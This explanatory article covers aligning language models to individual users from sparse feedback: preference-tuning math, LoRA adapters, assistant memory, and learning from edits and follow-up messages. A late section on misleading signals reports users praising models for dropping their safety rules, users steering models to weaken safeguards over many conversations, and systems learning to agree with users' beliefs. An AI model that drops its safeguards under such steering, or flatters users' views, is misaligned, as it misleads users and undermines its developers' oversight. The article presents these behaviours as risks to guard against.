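# Aligning generative models to individual users from little feedback, and training and storing a model variant for each user

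## What it means to align a model to one person

A generative model is a neural network that produces text, images or other content. Aligning one to a single person means adapting it so that its output fits what that person prefers. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) include both content and style in these preferences, and they object that the usual phrase "human preferences" hides how much people differ. For example, one user wants short answers, another wants every step, and a designer may want muted colours in every picture. Aligning a model to one person is difficult mostly because there is so little feedback to learn from. Developers tune a general assistant on thousands of human judgements or more, while one user supplies perhaps a few dozen.

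Most of the work concerns language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The network's weights, usually billions of numbers, determine these probabilities. Developers first set the weights by pretraining on a very large body of text. In personalisation, the base model is the pretrained model that all users share and whose weights stay fixed. It has usually already been through general preference tuning.

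### How preference tuning works

A model that has only been pretrained can continue good and bad text alike. Preference tuning makes the responses people like more probable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train the model on good examples, have it write two responses to each of many prompts, and ask people to mark the better response in each pair (a pairwise comparison).

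The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns comparisons into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of someone preferring response a to response b is

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The predicted probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. With no gap, each response has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73 per cent chance at a gap of one and a 95 per cent chance at a gap of three. Developers then train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Training minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons, where σ is the logistic function. This loss grows as the network scores the rejected response further above the preferred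 one.

In the last stage, developers adjust the language model to earn a high reward while staying close to its starting point π₀. They maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β controls how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, and without a penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

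How far a model can safely drift from its starting point depends on how many comparisons its reward was learned from. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence. Once K passes about log M, further drift gains nothing and may do harm. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the human annotator, the law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. The natural logarithm of M is about 3 for 20 comparisons and about 10 for 20,000, so a model tuned only on one user's choices should stay near its starting point. The theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so it is a rough guide for methods that use information from similar answers or from other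 users.

DPO, direct preference optimisation, is a short cut to the same objective. The penalised problem has an exact solution,

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The Z term is identical for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss that contains only the language model itself:

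−log σ( β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β log(π(b)/π₀(b)) ), with a preferred and b rejected.

Developers can minimise this directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each update raises the probability of a and lowers that of b, most strongly where the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. The π₀ term keeps the drift penalty in place, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. The method also still assumes that one reward function lies behind all the comparisons.

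### Two users with opposite tastes

Suppose Ana always picks the short answer and Ben always picks the long one. Their pooled choices split evenly, so the best-fitting reward gap between short and long answers is zero, and tuning leaves the model unchanged. If three users in five side with Ana instead, the fitted gap becomes log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, a model that initially wrote short and long answers equally often now writes short ones 98 per cent of the time, so the two users in five who prefer long answers rarely get them.

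With more than two candidates the outcome can be odder. Let Ana and Ben, with equal weight again, rank four answers to one question.

| Answer | Ana's rank | Ben's rank | Average share of rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines | 1 | 4 | 50% |
| A clear paragraph | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| A clumsy paragraph | 3 | 3 | 33% |
| Two pages | 4 | 1 | 50% |

Fitting one Bradley–Terry reward to these choices gives the clear paragraph a reward about 0.53 higher than either favourite. If all four answers were equally likely before tuning and β is 0.1, the tuned model writes the clear paragraph 99 per cent of the time. That is a defensible compromise when a system must give everyone the same answer, but a poor result when it can tell Ana from Ben.

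*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the preferences of people who disagree ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average chance of beating a rival. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that this rule favours answers no group strongly objects to and marks down polarising ones, which can reward blandness. The exact result requires unlimited comparisons and a reward that can take any value for each response, so real reward models follow it only approximately.

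### Sparse but rich feedback

A separate reward model for each user would remove the conflict, if users supplied enough data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reported that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Those were older models, but *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) still puts the usual requirement at thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The method in that paper needs a new user to answer only 10 to 20 questions, because it has already learned most of what it uses from other users' data.

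A comparison between two responses also carries little information, at most one bit. Twenty comparisons can therefore separate at most about a million hypotheses about a user, while a reward model has hundreds of millions of adjustable weights or more. Edits and written complaints carry more information. If a user deletes the opening compliment from a draft and turns a list into a sentence, the edit shows which words were wrong and what belonged in their place. A complaint such as "stop explaining what I already know" applies even to prompts for which the user has never compared responses. Feedback is sparse but rich when each user gives few signals but each signal carries much information.

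Rich signals also have weaknesses. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* that explicit statements of preference are precise but scarce, since people may be reluctant to share their preferences, unable to put them into words or unaware of them. Implicit evidence, such as a user's writing or clicks, is plentiful but noisy and inconsistent.

The two kinds of evidence can also conflict. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a learner who keeps asking for direct answers when hints would better serve the learner's goal. No estimation method can determine whether the requests or the goal should count as the user's preference, so the developer has to decide. Guan and colleagues place honesty and harmlessness above personal taste and adapt to the user only within those bounds.

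### What a system can keep for each user

Per-user state means anything the system stores to personalise the model for one user. The sizes below assume a language model with 8 billion weights, 32 layers and internal vectors of 4,096 numbers, at two bytes per number.

| Form | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Text profile | 200 words | about 1 kilobyte |
| Preference weights | 10 numbers | 20 bytes |
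| Soft prompt | 20 vectors | about 160 kilobytes |
| Adapter | LoRA of rank 8 on two matrices per layer | about 8 megabytes |
| Full copy | all 8 billion weights | 16 gigabytes |

Preference weights need less storage than a profile, but they come second because they work only with shared parameters that developers must first train on many people's data.

A text profile works through in-context learning. The probabilities a language model assigns depend on all the text it is currently processing, called its context, so adding a description of the user or a few examples of corrected answers will change the output without changing any weights. The effect lasts only while that text is in the context. The system can summarise the user's history into a profile or retrieve the relevant parts for each request. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) notes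 that summaries lose information and that retrieval can bring in irrelevant records.

Preference weights describe a user's reward as a mixture of base reward functions that everyone shares. In the notation of Shenfeld and colleagues, user i has the reward

r_i(x, y) = λ₁φ₁(x, y) + λ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λ_Jφ_J(x, y),

where the φ are the shared functions and the λ are the user's own numbers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives conciseness and formality as examples of what a base function might score. Two functions are enough for Ana and Ben. Let brevity score the four answers, in the order of the earlier table, as 1, 0, 0 and −1, and let clarity score them as 0, ½, −½ and 0. Weights of (2, 1) then reproduce Ana's whole ranking and (−2, 1) reproduce Ben's. The weights only score responses, so the system still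 needs some way to make the base model produce high-scoring ones.

A soft prompt is a set of learned vectors placed before the user's text. Words also enter the network as vectors, but those in a soft prompt need not match any word. The developer therefore needs access to the model's input layer, which a service that accepts only text does not offer.

Adapters go further into the network. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes the behaviour of a frozen base model, and the commonest kind is LoRA, low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. Take one weight matrix W with m rows and n columns. LoRA leaves W alone and replaces it in use with

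W + BA,

where B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The inner dimension r is the rank. Training changes only B and A, usually starting with B at zero so that the personalised model begins identical to the base model. The number of new parameters is r × (m + n). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8 that comes to 8 × 8,192 = 65,536, against 16,777,216 in W itself, or one part in 256. A higher rank allows more complicated changes and costs proportionally more.

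Training a full copy of the model for one user can change every weight, but Guan and colleagues say keeping a copy for each user is prohibitively expensive. They put adapters at under 1 per cent of a model's parameters. They list overfitting to limited personal data and loss of general abilities among the main difficulties of storing preferences in weights, whether in full copies or adapters.

### How deployed assistants personalise

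The large commercial assistants mostly place text about the user in the prompt. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page current in October 2026, lists the sources of this text as past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The system looks for relevant context only when that is likely to improve a response. According to OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming*, ChatGPT in 2024 saved individual facts during a conversation, mostly when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember". Since 2025 a background process has also condensed past chats into memories. The 2026 version updates memories as time passes, so that a planned trip is later recorded as a past one.

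Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a similar arrangement, in which Claude saves memories as separate topics that the user can read and edit, and retrieves from older conversations. Google lists custom instructions, past chats and connected apps as possible additions to Gemini's prompt. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that a user's emails and photos often exceed Gemini 3's one-million-token context by orders of magnitude, so a step called "context packing" selects and condenses what seems relevant.

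None of these companies' documents mentions weights trained for a single user, although that does not rule out unpublished experiments. They discuss training only for the shared model. OpenAI, for example, may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns the setting off. OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization* (2026), a guide to building a travel assistant, recommends that outside developers also personalize through the prompt. The assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, includes a structured profile and dated notes, and the user's latest message overrides anything stored.

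A text memory takes little compute and users can inspect it, but the model can still misuse a stored fact. Venkatachary reports that Gemini may plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them, or suggest a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak. A preference also has to be put into words before a text memory can use it. This works better for "I'm vegetarian" than for a taste in prose rhythm that the user recognises but cannot describe. Such tastes are one reason to learn from comparisons and edits.

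### The order of the work

A developer who wants to go beyond a text profile starts by collecting feedback, and the signals available limit every later step. The developer then estimates the user's preferences from those signals, usually with help from other users' data, and uses the estimate to steer the shared model or train an adapter for the user. Some methods combine these steps by fitting the adapter directly to the feedback. The developer must also store the result for each user, so the storage needed grows with the number of users. When a request arrives, the system has to load the right user's state without slowing other requests. Testing has to establish whether users prefer the result, because a model can fit their past choices well and still not produce outputs they prefer. Maintenance continues for as long as the user stays, because tastes change, people ask for their data to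 be deleted, and an adapter trained for one base model will not generally work with its successor.

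## Collecting feedback: comparisons, edits and follow-up messages

A developer can ask users for feedback or record what they already do. Developers usually have to ask for comparisons, since few people want two responses to the same question. Edits and follow-up messages arise in ordinary use. People correct a drafted email before sending it, and when they dislike an answer, they often say so in their next message.

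A comparison can carry far less information than its upper limit of one bit. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user picks the lower-reward response 27 per cent of the time when the rewards differ by one, so the choice carries at most 0.16 bits about which response the user really prefers. An edit can carry much more. Replacing one word of a 200-word draft with any of 50,000 others selects one of ten million possible edits, which is about 23 bits. This figure is also an upper limit on what the edit reveals about the user's taste, because much of the information concerns the subject of the draft.

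| Signal | What it shows | Cost to the user | Typical noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which response is better, with no reason | Reading a second response and choosing | Near-random choices between similar responses |
| Edit | The text the user wanted | Rewriting, often needed anyway | Partial repairs; facts and style changed together |
| Follow-up message | The fault, and sometimes the remedy | A sentence or two | Vague complaints, new requests, changes of topic |

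Follow-up messages are the most plentiful of the three in chat logs. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27 per cent were the first message in a conversation, and 40 per cent were new requests. In another 27 per cent, the user retried a request and gave some feedback on the last response. In 5 per cent, the user retried without giving feedback, and in 1 per cent the user expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83 per cent of messages contained feedback from a user retrying a request.

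These shares are rough because feedback is hard to recognise. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled by hand every user turn after the first in 109 conversations. Two annotators agreed fairly well on whether a turn contained feedback (a kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance) and less well on the kind of feedback (0.60). Even with an improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini found only 36 per cent of the feedback, and 39 per cent of the turns it flagged contained none.

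Much feedback also has little to do with personal taste. *PersonaForge* (2026) found explicit error signals in 39 per cent of multi-turn sessions in logs of AI agents that run tools for their users. About 7,000 of the corrections concerned context the agent had lost, 2,100 a wrong approach, and 1,900 format. A developer who treats every correction as a preference will mostly record the base model's mistakes.

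### Turning edits into written preferences

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed PRELUDE, a framework that infers a description of the user's taste from past edits and adds it to the prompt. The model's weights stay fixed because tuning a model for every user is expensive and can invalidate the safety testing done before release. The aim is to reduce the total edit distance, which is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn each draft into the user's final version, added up over all drafts.

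Their algorithm for this, CIPHER, repeats the following steps for each new task:

1. An encoder turns the task (a document to summarise, say) into a vector, and the system finds the most similar past tasks, either one or five of them in the experiments.
2. The system fetches the preference descriptions stored with those tasks. If there are several, the language model merges them into one.
3. The model writes a draft with that description in its prompt.
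4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the edit distance exceeds a threshold, the model receives the draft and the edited version and writes a description of the preference that best explains the change. If the user changed little or nothing, the system keeps the description it has just used.
6. The system stores the description with the task's vector.

The exception in step 5 matters because a model asked to explain a nearly empty edit will answer that the user has no particular preference, when the user changed little because the stored description was right.

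Storing descriptions by task lets the system handle a user whose preferences vary. In the experiments, GPT-4 played a user who wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages, a question-and-answer style for film reviews, and other styles for three other kinds of document. The system was not told which kind it was handling. Over 200 rounds, the best version of CIPHER reduced total edit distance by just under a third on summaries, from 48,269 to 32,974, and by 73 per cent on emails, from 31,103 to 8,391. A baseline that inferred a single preference from all past edits did worse on summaries than no learning, with an edit distance of 57,915. Putting the five most relevant past edits straight into the prompt reduced the edit distance on summaries to 38,560, but used more than twice as many tokens as CIPHER.

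A model given the true preference needed only 6,573 edits on summaries, so most of the possible gain was still missing. Some of the delay is visible in the stored descriptions. For Reddit posts, the simulated user wanted a second-person narrative, but a description from round 14 mentions only "concise and coherent storytelling". A description from round 102 mentions the second person.

Gao and colleagues also ran two small tests with people. Seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 73 per cent of the pairs the majority favoured CIPHER over the baseline that reused past edits. Three others edited outputs to fit a preference they had been given. Nobody in either test was using the system for their own writing, so the drop in edit distance is a result about simulated users.

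### One edit as three kinds of training data

A developer who is willing to change weights can use an edit in several ways. Write x for the task, y for the model's draft and y′ for the user's version. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that this one record contains three familiar kinds of feedback:

- **A supervised example.** Training raises log π(y′ | x), the probability of the user's version.
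- **A preference.** The user changed y into y′, so DPO can treat y′ as the preferred response and y as the rejected one.
- **A cost.** The edit distance between y and y′ measures how bad the draft was. A second network learns to predict this cost, and reinforcement learning trains the model to write drafts with a low predicted cost.

Their analysis starts from an assumption about how people edit. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user shown y turns it into y′, and let π* be the ideal model, which minimises expected edit cost plus the usual drift penalty. The assumption is

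q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x).

One assumption is that users change worse text into better text more often than the reverse, in proportion to how much more probable the better text is under the ideal model. Pairs of drafts and edits therefore obey the Bradley–Terry formula, which justifies using DPO on them even though a person wrote one of the two texts. A second assumption is that the user can turn any draft into the ideal response in a single edit with probability at least γ.

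Under these assumptions, each way of using edits has a different weakness. Supervised training leaves an error of up to roughly (1 − γ) × D, where D is the distance between the original model and the ideal one, and more data does not remove it. If users fix everything they dislike, γ is high and the error is small, but if they fix only one thing, the model learns to imitate half-repaired text. DPO avoids this lasting error because even a half-repaired draft is better than the original, but it needs more data when the logged drafts and edits cover too little of what the trained model might write. Learning a cost is the most efficient of the three when the cost function is simple and the original model already writes near-ideal responses fairly often.

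Misra and colleagues therefore combine methods. Their early ensemble trains one model on the sum of the DPO loss and the supervised loss. Their late ensemble trains separate models and chooses among them during use. At round t it picks the model with the lowest value of

C/N − α√(log t / N),

where C is the total edit cost the model has incurred so far, N is the number of times the system has used it, and α sets how much to explore. The subtracted term favours models the system has rarely tried.

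They tested this with simulated users on the tasks from the CIPHER experiments. During data collection, a thorough user corrected every fault and a partial user corrected a random selection of them. The test user was always thorough. The table gives the average edit distance divided by draft length.

| Method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
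|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, supervised training on summaries produced a large gain from thorough edits and almost none from partial ones. DPO made summaries worse in one case, possibly in part because the DPO models tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. The worst-case gap to the best method was about 0.16 for each of the two ensembles, 0.58 for supervised training and 0.87 for DPO. The researchers did not test the cost-based method, which they found hard to implement.

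Each training set held 10,000 or 20,000 edits, far more than one person makes in a reasonable time. The late ensemble looks more practical for a single user because it can train on other people's edits and then only has to find which of a few trained models suits that user. In the tests, it had 200 rounds to do this.

### Learning from the user's next message

Users seldom provide a corrected text in conversation, but they do reply, and a language model given the reply can usually identify what was wrong with its answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses this ability to train the model. Its method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from the output it produces when given more information.

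Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's next message. The model has already assigned a probability to each token of y. The system now adds o to the prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer, and has the same model score the same tokens again. The signal for token number i is the log-ratio

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(y_i | x, earlier tokens).

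Training raises a token's probability when the value is positive, meaning that the token became more probable given the reply, and lowers it when the value is negative.

This rule follows from asking the model to imitate its own hindsight. At one position, let p(v) be the original probability of token v and h(v) its probability after the model has read the reply. Training holds h fixed and minimises

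KL(p ‖ h) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/h(v)).

The gradient of this sum with respect to the weights is Σ ∇p(v) log(p(v)/h(v)) + Σ ∇p(v). The second sum is zero because the probabilities add up to one. Since ∇p(v) = p(v)∇log p(v), the first sum equals the average of −A(v)∇log p(v) over tokens drawn from p, where A(v) = log h(v) − log p(v). The model drew the tokens of its answer from p, so each one gives an unbiased estimate of that average. The system therefore needs only one more scoring pass, without a second answer or a reward model.

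In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." Training can use this complaint without anyone writing the right answer or marking the wrong words. With invented numbers, if the model gives "YES" a probability of 0.70 before reading the complaint and 0.80 after, the log-ratio is log(0.80/0.70), or +0.13. If the probability of the comma after "YES" falls from 0.60 to 0.03, its log-ratio is log(0.03/0.60), or −3.0. Training then makes "YES" slightly more likely and the comma much less likely, which moves probability to the alternatives at that point, including ending the answer there.

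Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that the expected log-ratio of a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term, if users choose their replies according to reward and the model updates on a reply by Bayes' rule. These assumptions are strong, and the normalising term, unlike the Z in the derivation of DPO, depends on the answer and so does not cancel. The result is better read as a reason to expect the method to work than as a proof that it maximises reward.

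For a test on real data, they trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations with about 50,000 replies, selected because the users had reacted to the responses. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers against reference answers, and from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions. It also gained 0.8 to 2.5 points on tests of difficult prompts, creative writing and knowledge. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the difficult prompts, and two Olmo models gained at most 1.8 points on any test. When trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval but fell slightly on difficult prompts. These scores measure general quality after training on many people's replies, so they are weak evidence of how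 well a model fits one person.

The evidence for personalisation comes from simulated users. Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly summaries and replied to every summary that Qwen3-4B wrote. After 50 interactions (about three updates of 16 interactions each), the trained model beat the original in over 85 per cent of comparisons, and after 200 (about twelve updates) in over 95 per cent. It performed as well as, and at times better than, the original model with the user's preferences in its prompt. When the researchers reversed the preference after 250 interactions, the model soon dropped the old style and adopted the new one. In a longer run with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the user, a model learned three compatible preferences in turn, over 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones.

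These runs gave the method unusually clean data. The simulated user was told to comment only on the preferences in its profile, and the judge, the same model with the same profile, was told to ignore factual correctness. At the rate Jin and colleagues found in WildChat, a real person would send about 190 messages before 50 of them contained feedback, and many of those 50 would concern errors. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate the first feedback on each task for relevance, diagnosis, specificity and actionability. Simulated feedback passed on all four in 97 per cent of tasks, compared with 50 per cent for feedback from real users. The gap barely changed when the simulated and real tasks were matched by kind.

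### Rewriting the rejected answer

Jin and colleagues use the same follow-up messages in a more conventional method, which they call reinforcement learning from human interaction. When a user tries again with feedback, the model uses the feedback to rewrite its earlier answer, and the rewrite and the original form a pair for DPO. For the many requests with no such follow-up, the model generates 64 answers, a reward model scores them using a summary of the user's past preferences, and the best and worst form the pair. The summary, or persona, is also in the prompt during training. All users therefore share one set of trained weights, and the only thing stored for each user is a short text, whereas the self-distillation runs produced a separately trained model for each simulated user.

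The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with the rewriting method on data from 1,268 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 compared its answers with the original ChatGPT answers in the last five conversations of 100 users. The overall win rate rose from 32.5 to 54.9 per cent with rewrites and a persona in the prompt. A control that rewrote answers without seeing the user's feedback reached 47.3 per cent, so the feedback accounts for about a third of the gain. In a human study, ten participants preferred the trained models to the original Llama in 73 to 74 per cent of turns, though they were judging on behalf of the WildChat users.

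Without a reward model to filter out poor rewrites and low-quality examples, the improvement in that evaluation shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Some of the noise came from the study's own design. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages, so many complaints referred to an answer that was no longer there. The filter is also a problem for personalisation, because Jin and colleagues list signals "misaligned with common expectations" among the noise to be removed, and a user's unusual but genuine taste can fit that description.

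### Signals that mislead

Silence is the most common ambiguous signal. A user who stops writing may be satisfied, may have given up or may have finished the job elsewhere. Self-distillation cannot use the last answer in a conversation because no reply follows it, so training excluded about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in the curated WildChat set, which had only one exchange. CIPHER instead counts an unedited draft as confirmation, which is reasonable if the user goes on to send the email but risky if the user just closes the window.

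Changes of topic do little damage to this method. If a user asks for an email and then types "What is 27*4?", the second message barely alters the probabilities of the words in the email, so the log-ratios stay near zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues found this pattern in the unrelated replies they examined, with an occasional weak positive signal. A method that sorts messages into praise and complaint lacks this protection, because it gives a misclassified topic change the same weight as any other example.

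Users sometimes praise a model for behavior it shouldn't learn. In one of the two chat collections that Liu and colleagues studied, many of the prompts behind positive feedback were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules, and users praised it for complying. To learn from complaints, the researchers had a stronger model rewrite the answers that had drawn them, then trained smaller models on the rewrites. These models usually did better on 80 short questions than models trained on fresh answers to the same prompts, but worse on longer, more fully specified tasks. One explanation they offer is that the models learned to guess at unspoken wishes even when the instructions were complete. The training also pooled all users' complaints, so it applied individual preferences to everyone.

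A user can also steer the model on purpose. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt to weaken the model's safeguards over many conversations. They suggest writing principles into the hindsight prompt, but did not test this. Sincere users can cause a milder problem. Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, warn that a system may treat a user's approval as a reason to agree with their beliefs, and that repeated training can reinforce this. A developer can reduce the risk by training on feedback about style and format and leaving out feedback about whether a claim is true.

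Corrections that apply to one task but not the next are the hardest signals to handle. Li and colleagues split each follow-up message into parts and compare each part with the original request. If every valid answer to the request must satisfy the part, as with a factual correction, it should change the model's default behaviour. If only some valid answers would satisfy it, as with a request for a kitchen analogy, it is an optional refinement. The remaining parts, such as a sudden request for a poem, provide no information about the answer. In real conversations, about 19 per cent of the parts were of the first kind, 43 per cent were refinements and 38 per cent were unusable.

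Their system trains one LoRA adapter on the necessary corrections, by self-distillation, and another to read a draft and decide whether it needs a refinement. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, the system raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation on whole messages reached 49.6. With a second model, using one adapter for both kinds of correction lowered the score by about two points. Classifying corrections this way does not show which ones reflect a user's lasting preferences. A kitchen analogy is optional for the task, but a user who asks for analogies every week has a lasting preference, which only repetition across tasks can reveal.

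Hwang and colleagues look for that repetition. Their system reads the history in chunks, writes hypotheses about the user with a confidence from 1 to 5, and periodically compares recent sets of hypotheses to merge, revise or drop them. It then adds the hypotheses to the prompt during self-distillation. In 250 interactions with simulated users, self-distillation on the raw history was unstable early on with Qwen3.5-4B, while with Gemma4-4B it started well and then deteriorated. Doubling the context did not prevent a decline in the later interactions. The version with hypotheses stayed stable at both context sizes, but its average win rate over the whole run differed only slightly, by -0.7 to +4.4 points depending on the model. The user can also read the hypotheses and delete a wrong one before it affects the weights.

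## Estimating one user's preferences from a few comparisons

A reward model trained from scratch on ten comparisons has far more weights than there are answers to fit. Even if training adjusts only the 4,096 weights of a typical final layer, some setting of them will almost always reproduce any ten answers, including answers the user chose by tossing a coin. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the model will predict the eleventh answer.

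The same thing happens with somewhat more data. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) trained a full reward model for each of 18 simulated users. Ten were fantasy characters who each made 64 choices among three actions, and eight were assistant users who each made 50 choices among four explanations. The models matched 96 to nearly 100 per cent of the choices they had trained on but only 63 to 72 per cent of new ones. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model trained on one user's answers alone needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full accuracy.

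An alternative, PReF (personalization via reward factorization), learns the base reward functions φ from many people's data, so a new user's answers only have to determine the J preference weights λ. Two weights can reproduce just 20 of the 1,024 possible patterns of answers to ten comparisons, so a good fit is evidence that the model has captured the user's preferences. Six weights can reproduce 764 of those patterns, which makes a good fit weak evidence, but only about 3 per cent of the patterns for twenty comparisons. The number of base functions therefore has to stay small relative to the number of answers.

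### Learning the base functions

PReF arranges the training data as a matrix with one row per user and one column per comparison. A cell holds 1 if the user preferred the first response and 0 if the user preferred the second. The model gives the probability of a 1 in row i and column m as

P_im = σ(λ_i · Φ_m), where Φ_m = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂).

Ana always picks the shorter response and Ben always picks the longer one. Both of their rows can be described completely by one number per comparison, the difference in length, and one weight per user, with opposite signs for Ana and Ben. Other tastes need more functions than the difference in length, but a handful can still account for thousands of cells.

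Training has three steps:

1. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a matrix by the product of two thinner ones, splits the matrix into J numbers per user and J numbers per comparison. These are rough starting values for λ and Φ.
2. A neural network learns to output the starting Φ from the text of the prompt and responses, so that the system can also score responses outside the matrix.
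3. Training adjusts the network and the user weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

The starting values matter because training must learn both the weights and the base functions they multiply, which creates many poor local solutions. When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random values, the results varied much more from run to run. Doubling every base function and halving every weight would leave all predictions unchanged, so the penalty is used to fix the scale of the functions and weights.

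Many different mixtures of the base functions fit equally well, so a learned function doesn't necessarily correspond to a quality with a name. But in a model trained on simulated users, GPT-4 labelled two of the main directions "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which resemble traits the researchers had given those users.

The method needs many users to judge the same comparisons, and few datasets provide that. In PRISM, which records 1,500 people from 75 countries talking to language models, each person judged responses to their own prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had language models simulate the participants and judge shared comparisons. Fifty simulated users judged each comparison, which filled about 3 per cent of the matrix of users and comparisons. With 40 answers per new user, using more than six base functions added little accuracy.

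### A new user with three answers

For a new user the base functions stay fixed, and finding the weights is ordinary logistic regression. Let Δ be the base scores of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The system minimises

−Σ log σ(λ · Δ) + (β/2) × (λ₁² + … + λ_J²),

where the sum runs over the user's answers and β sets the strength of the penalty (an L2 penalty). This problem has a single solution, which a computer finds in a moment.

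For example, the two base functions could be brevity and formality. Brevity is 1 for a brief response and 0 for a long one, and formality is 1 for a formal response and 0 for an informal one. The user makes three choices.

| Choice | Brevity difference | Formality difference |
|---|---|---|
| Brief over long, equally formal | 1 | 0 |
| Informal over formal, equally long | 0 | −1 |
| Brief and informal over long and formal | 1 | −1 |

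With β = 1, the quantity to minimise is

−log σ(λ₁) − log σ(−λ₂) − log σ(λ₁ − λ₂) + ½(λ₁² + λ₂²).

The two weights enter symmetrically with opposite signs, so the solution has the form (w, −w). Setting the derivative to zero gives w = σ(−w) + σ(−2w), so w ≈ 0.59 and the weights are about (0.59, −0.59). For a new pair, the model predicts that this user will prefer a brief, informal response to a long, formal one with probability σ(1.18), or about 76 per cent. If the pair is a brief, formal response and a long, informal one, the two weights cancel and the model gives each response a 50 per cent chance of being preferred.

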